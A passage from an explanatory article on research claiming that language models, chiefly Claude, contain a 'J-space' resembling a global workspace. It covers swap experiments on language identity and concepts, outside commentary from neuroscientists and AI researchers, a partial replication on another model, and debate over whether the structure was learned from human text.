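| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
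| Continue the passage | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed what the model reported and what it inferred from the language, but not its routine ability to write in Spanish. Global workspace theory makes a similar distinction between deliberate and automatic processing in people.

Another experiment looked at the count of characters in a line, which the model has to track to break lines at the right width. The count appeared in the J-space when someone asked for it, but not while the model was just continuing a text.

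The J-space also accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept. But when the model had to name something it had been told to think of, swapping the J-space part of that concept for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping everything else.

One apparent parallel with people is weaker than the others. The model represented a concept more when told to ignore it than when the concept wasn't mentioned, much as people told not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. But just mentioning a concept had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it, so the parallel may show only that models represent the words they read.

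### What outside experts made of it

Anthropic studied its own models, but it also invited and published comments from outside researchers. The commentators disagree about how much the results show (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the version of global workspace theory that applies to the brain, call the finding a landmark. They have an obvious interest in the theory's success, but they also list important differences between Claude and a brain.

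In people, a stimulus that becomes conscious triggers "ignition", in which activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain after about a quarter of a second and sustains itself. Activity from an unnoticed stimulus dies away. Dehaene and Naccache think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated in Claude, although its later layers do settle abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence. The J-space can hold about 25 words at a time, which seem to amount to roughly six separate ideas, while human working memory holds three or four items. The brain's workspace relies on loops that keep activity going, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word it produces.

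In a commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research accept that some of the model's representations have a privileged role in reports and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a single workspace. The representations might reach other parts of the model by separate mechanisms, with some serving arithmetic and others creative writing. The method could make them look more unified than they are, because it selects any representation that strongly affects the model's output. No one has shown, either, that the rest of the model consists of specialised modules for a workspace to connect.

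Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but took no position on whether it is a global workspace. His group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6, a smaller model from a different company. The translation experiments worked, and the ones on holding an idea in mind worked moderately well, but the ones on poetry and arithmetic failed. In the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate idea, so the result could not show that the model had used the intermediate idea. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy or that his team made mistakes. That is plausible, but for now the strongest results come from Anthropic's own models.

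More recent papers propose stricter tests. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) points out that in an ordinary language model, the supposed workspace shares a channel with all the other processing, so information could bypass it. The paper also describes a network that was built with a workspace but barely used it after training. Gurnee and colleagues did check for one kind of indirect route. In their two-step questions, swapping the part of an idea outside the J-space changed the answer 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the J-space fixed. *The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes a measure of how suddenly information becomes available throughout a model, which could be used to compare designs that share information in different ways.

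### Did the workspace come from the text?

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thought, one that brains and language models reached independently. But the models did not develop independently of us, because they learn from human writing. People mostly write about what they are aware of, so that writing is largely a record of what has already passed through human workspaces. A network trained to predict it might, for that reason alone, organise itself around ideas that can be put into words.

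Still, this is better evidence than a copied explanation of how to add, because the training text contains many descriptions of carrying the 1 but no record of how a brain separates the name of a language from the ability to write in it. Training rewarded the model for predicting words, whatever its internal organisation. To find out how much the text contributed, researchers could train a network on a wide range of tasks without any human text and look for a similar division, using its actions in place of words. A workspace in that network would be much stronger evidence that flexible thought requires one.

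The finding could also teach neuroscientists about brains. If a language model really does what a workspace does without the brain's loops, the loops are not necessary for those functions, though they may be necessary for others, such as keeping a thought going without new input. Dehaene and Naccache originally predicted that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, with long fibres connecting distant regions. In Claude, however, the same units carry the J-space and everything else, in overlapping patterns. Recent recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex hint that brains may also use overlapping patterns, and recordings from more neurons could show which arrangement they use.
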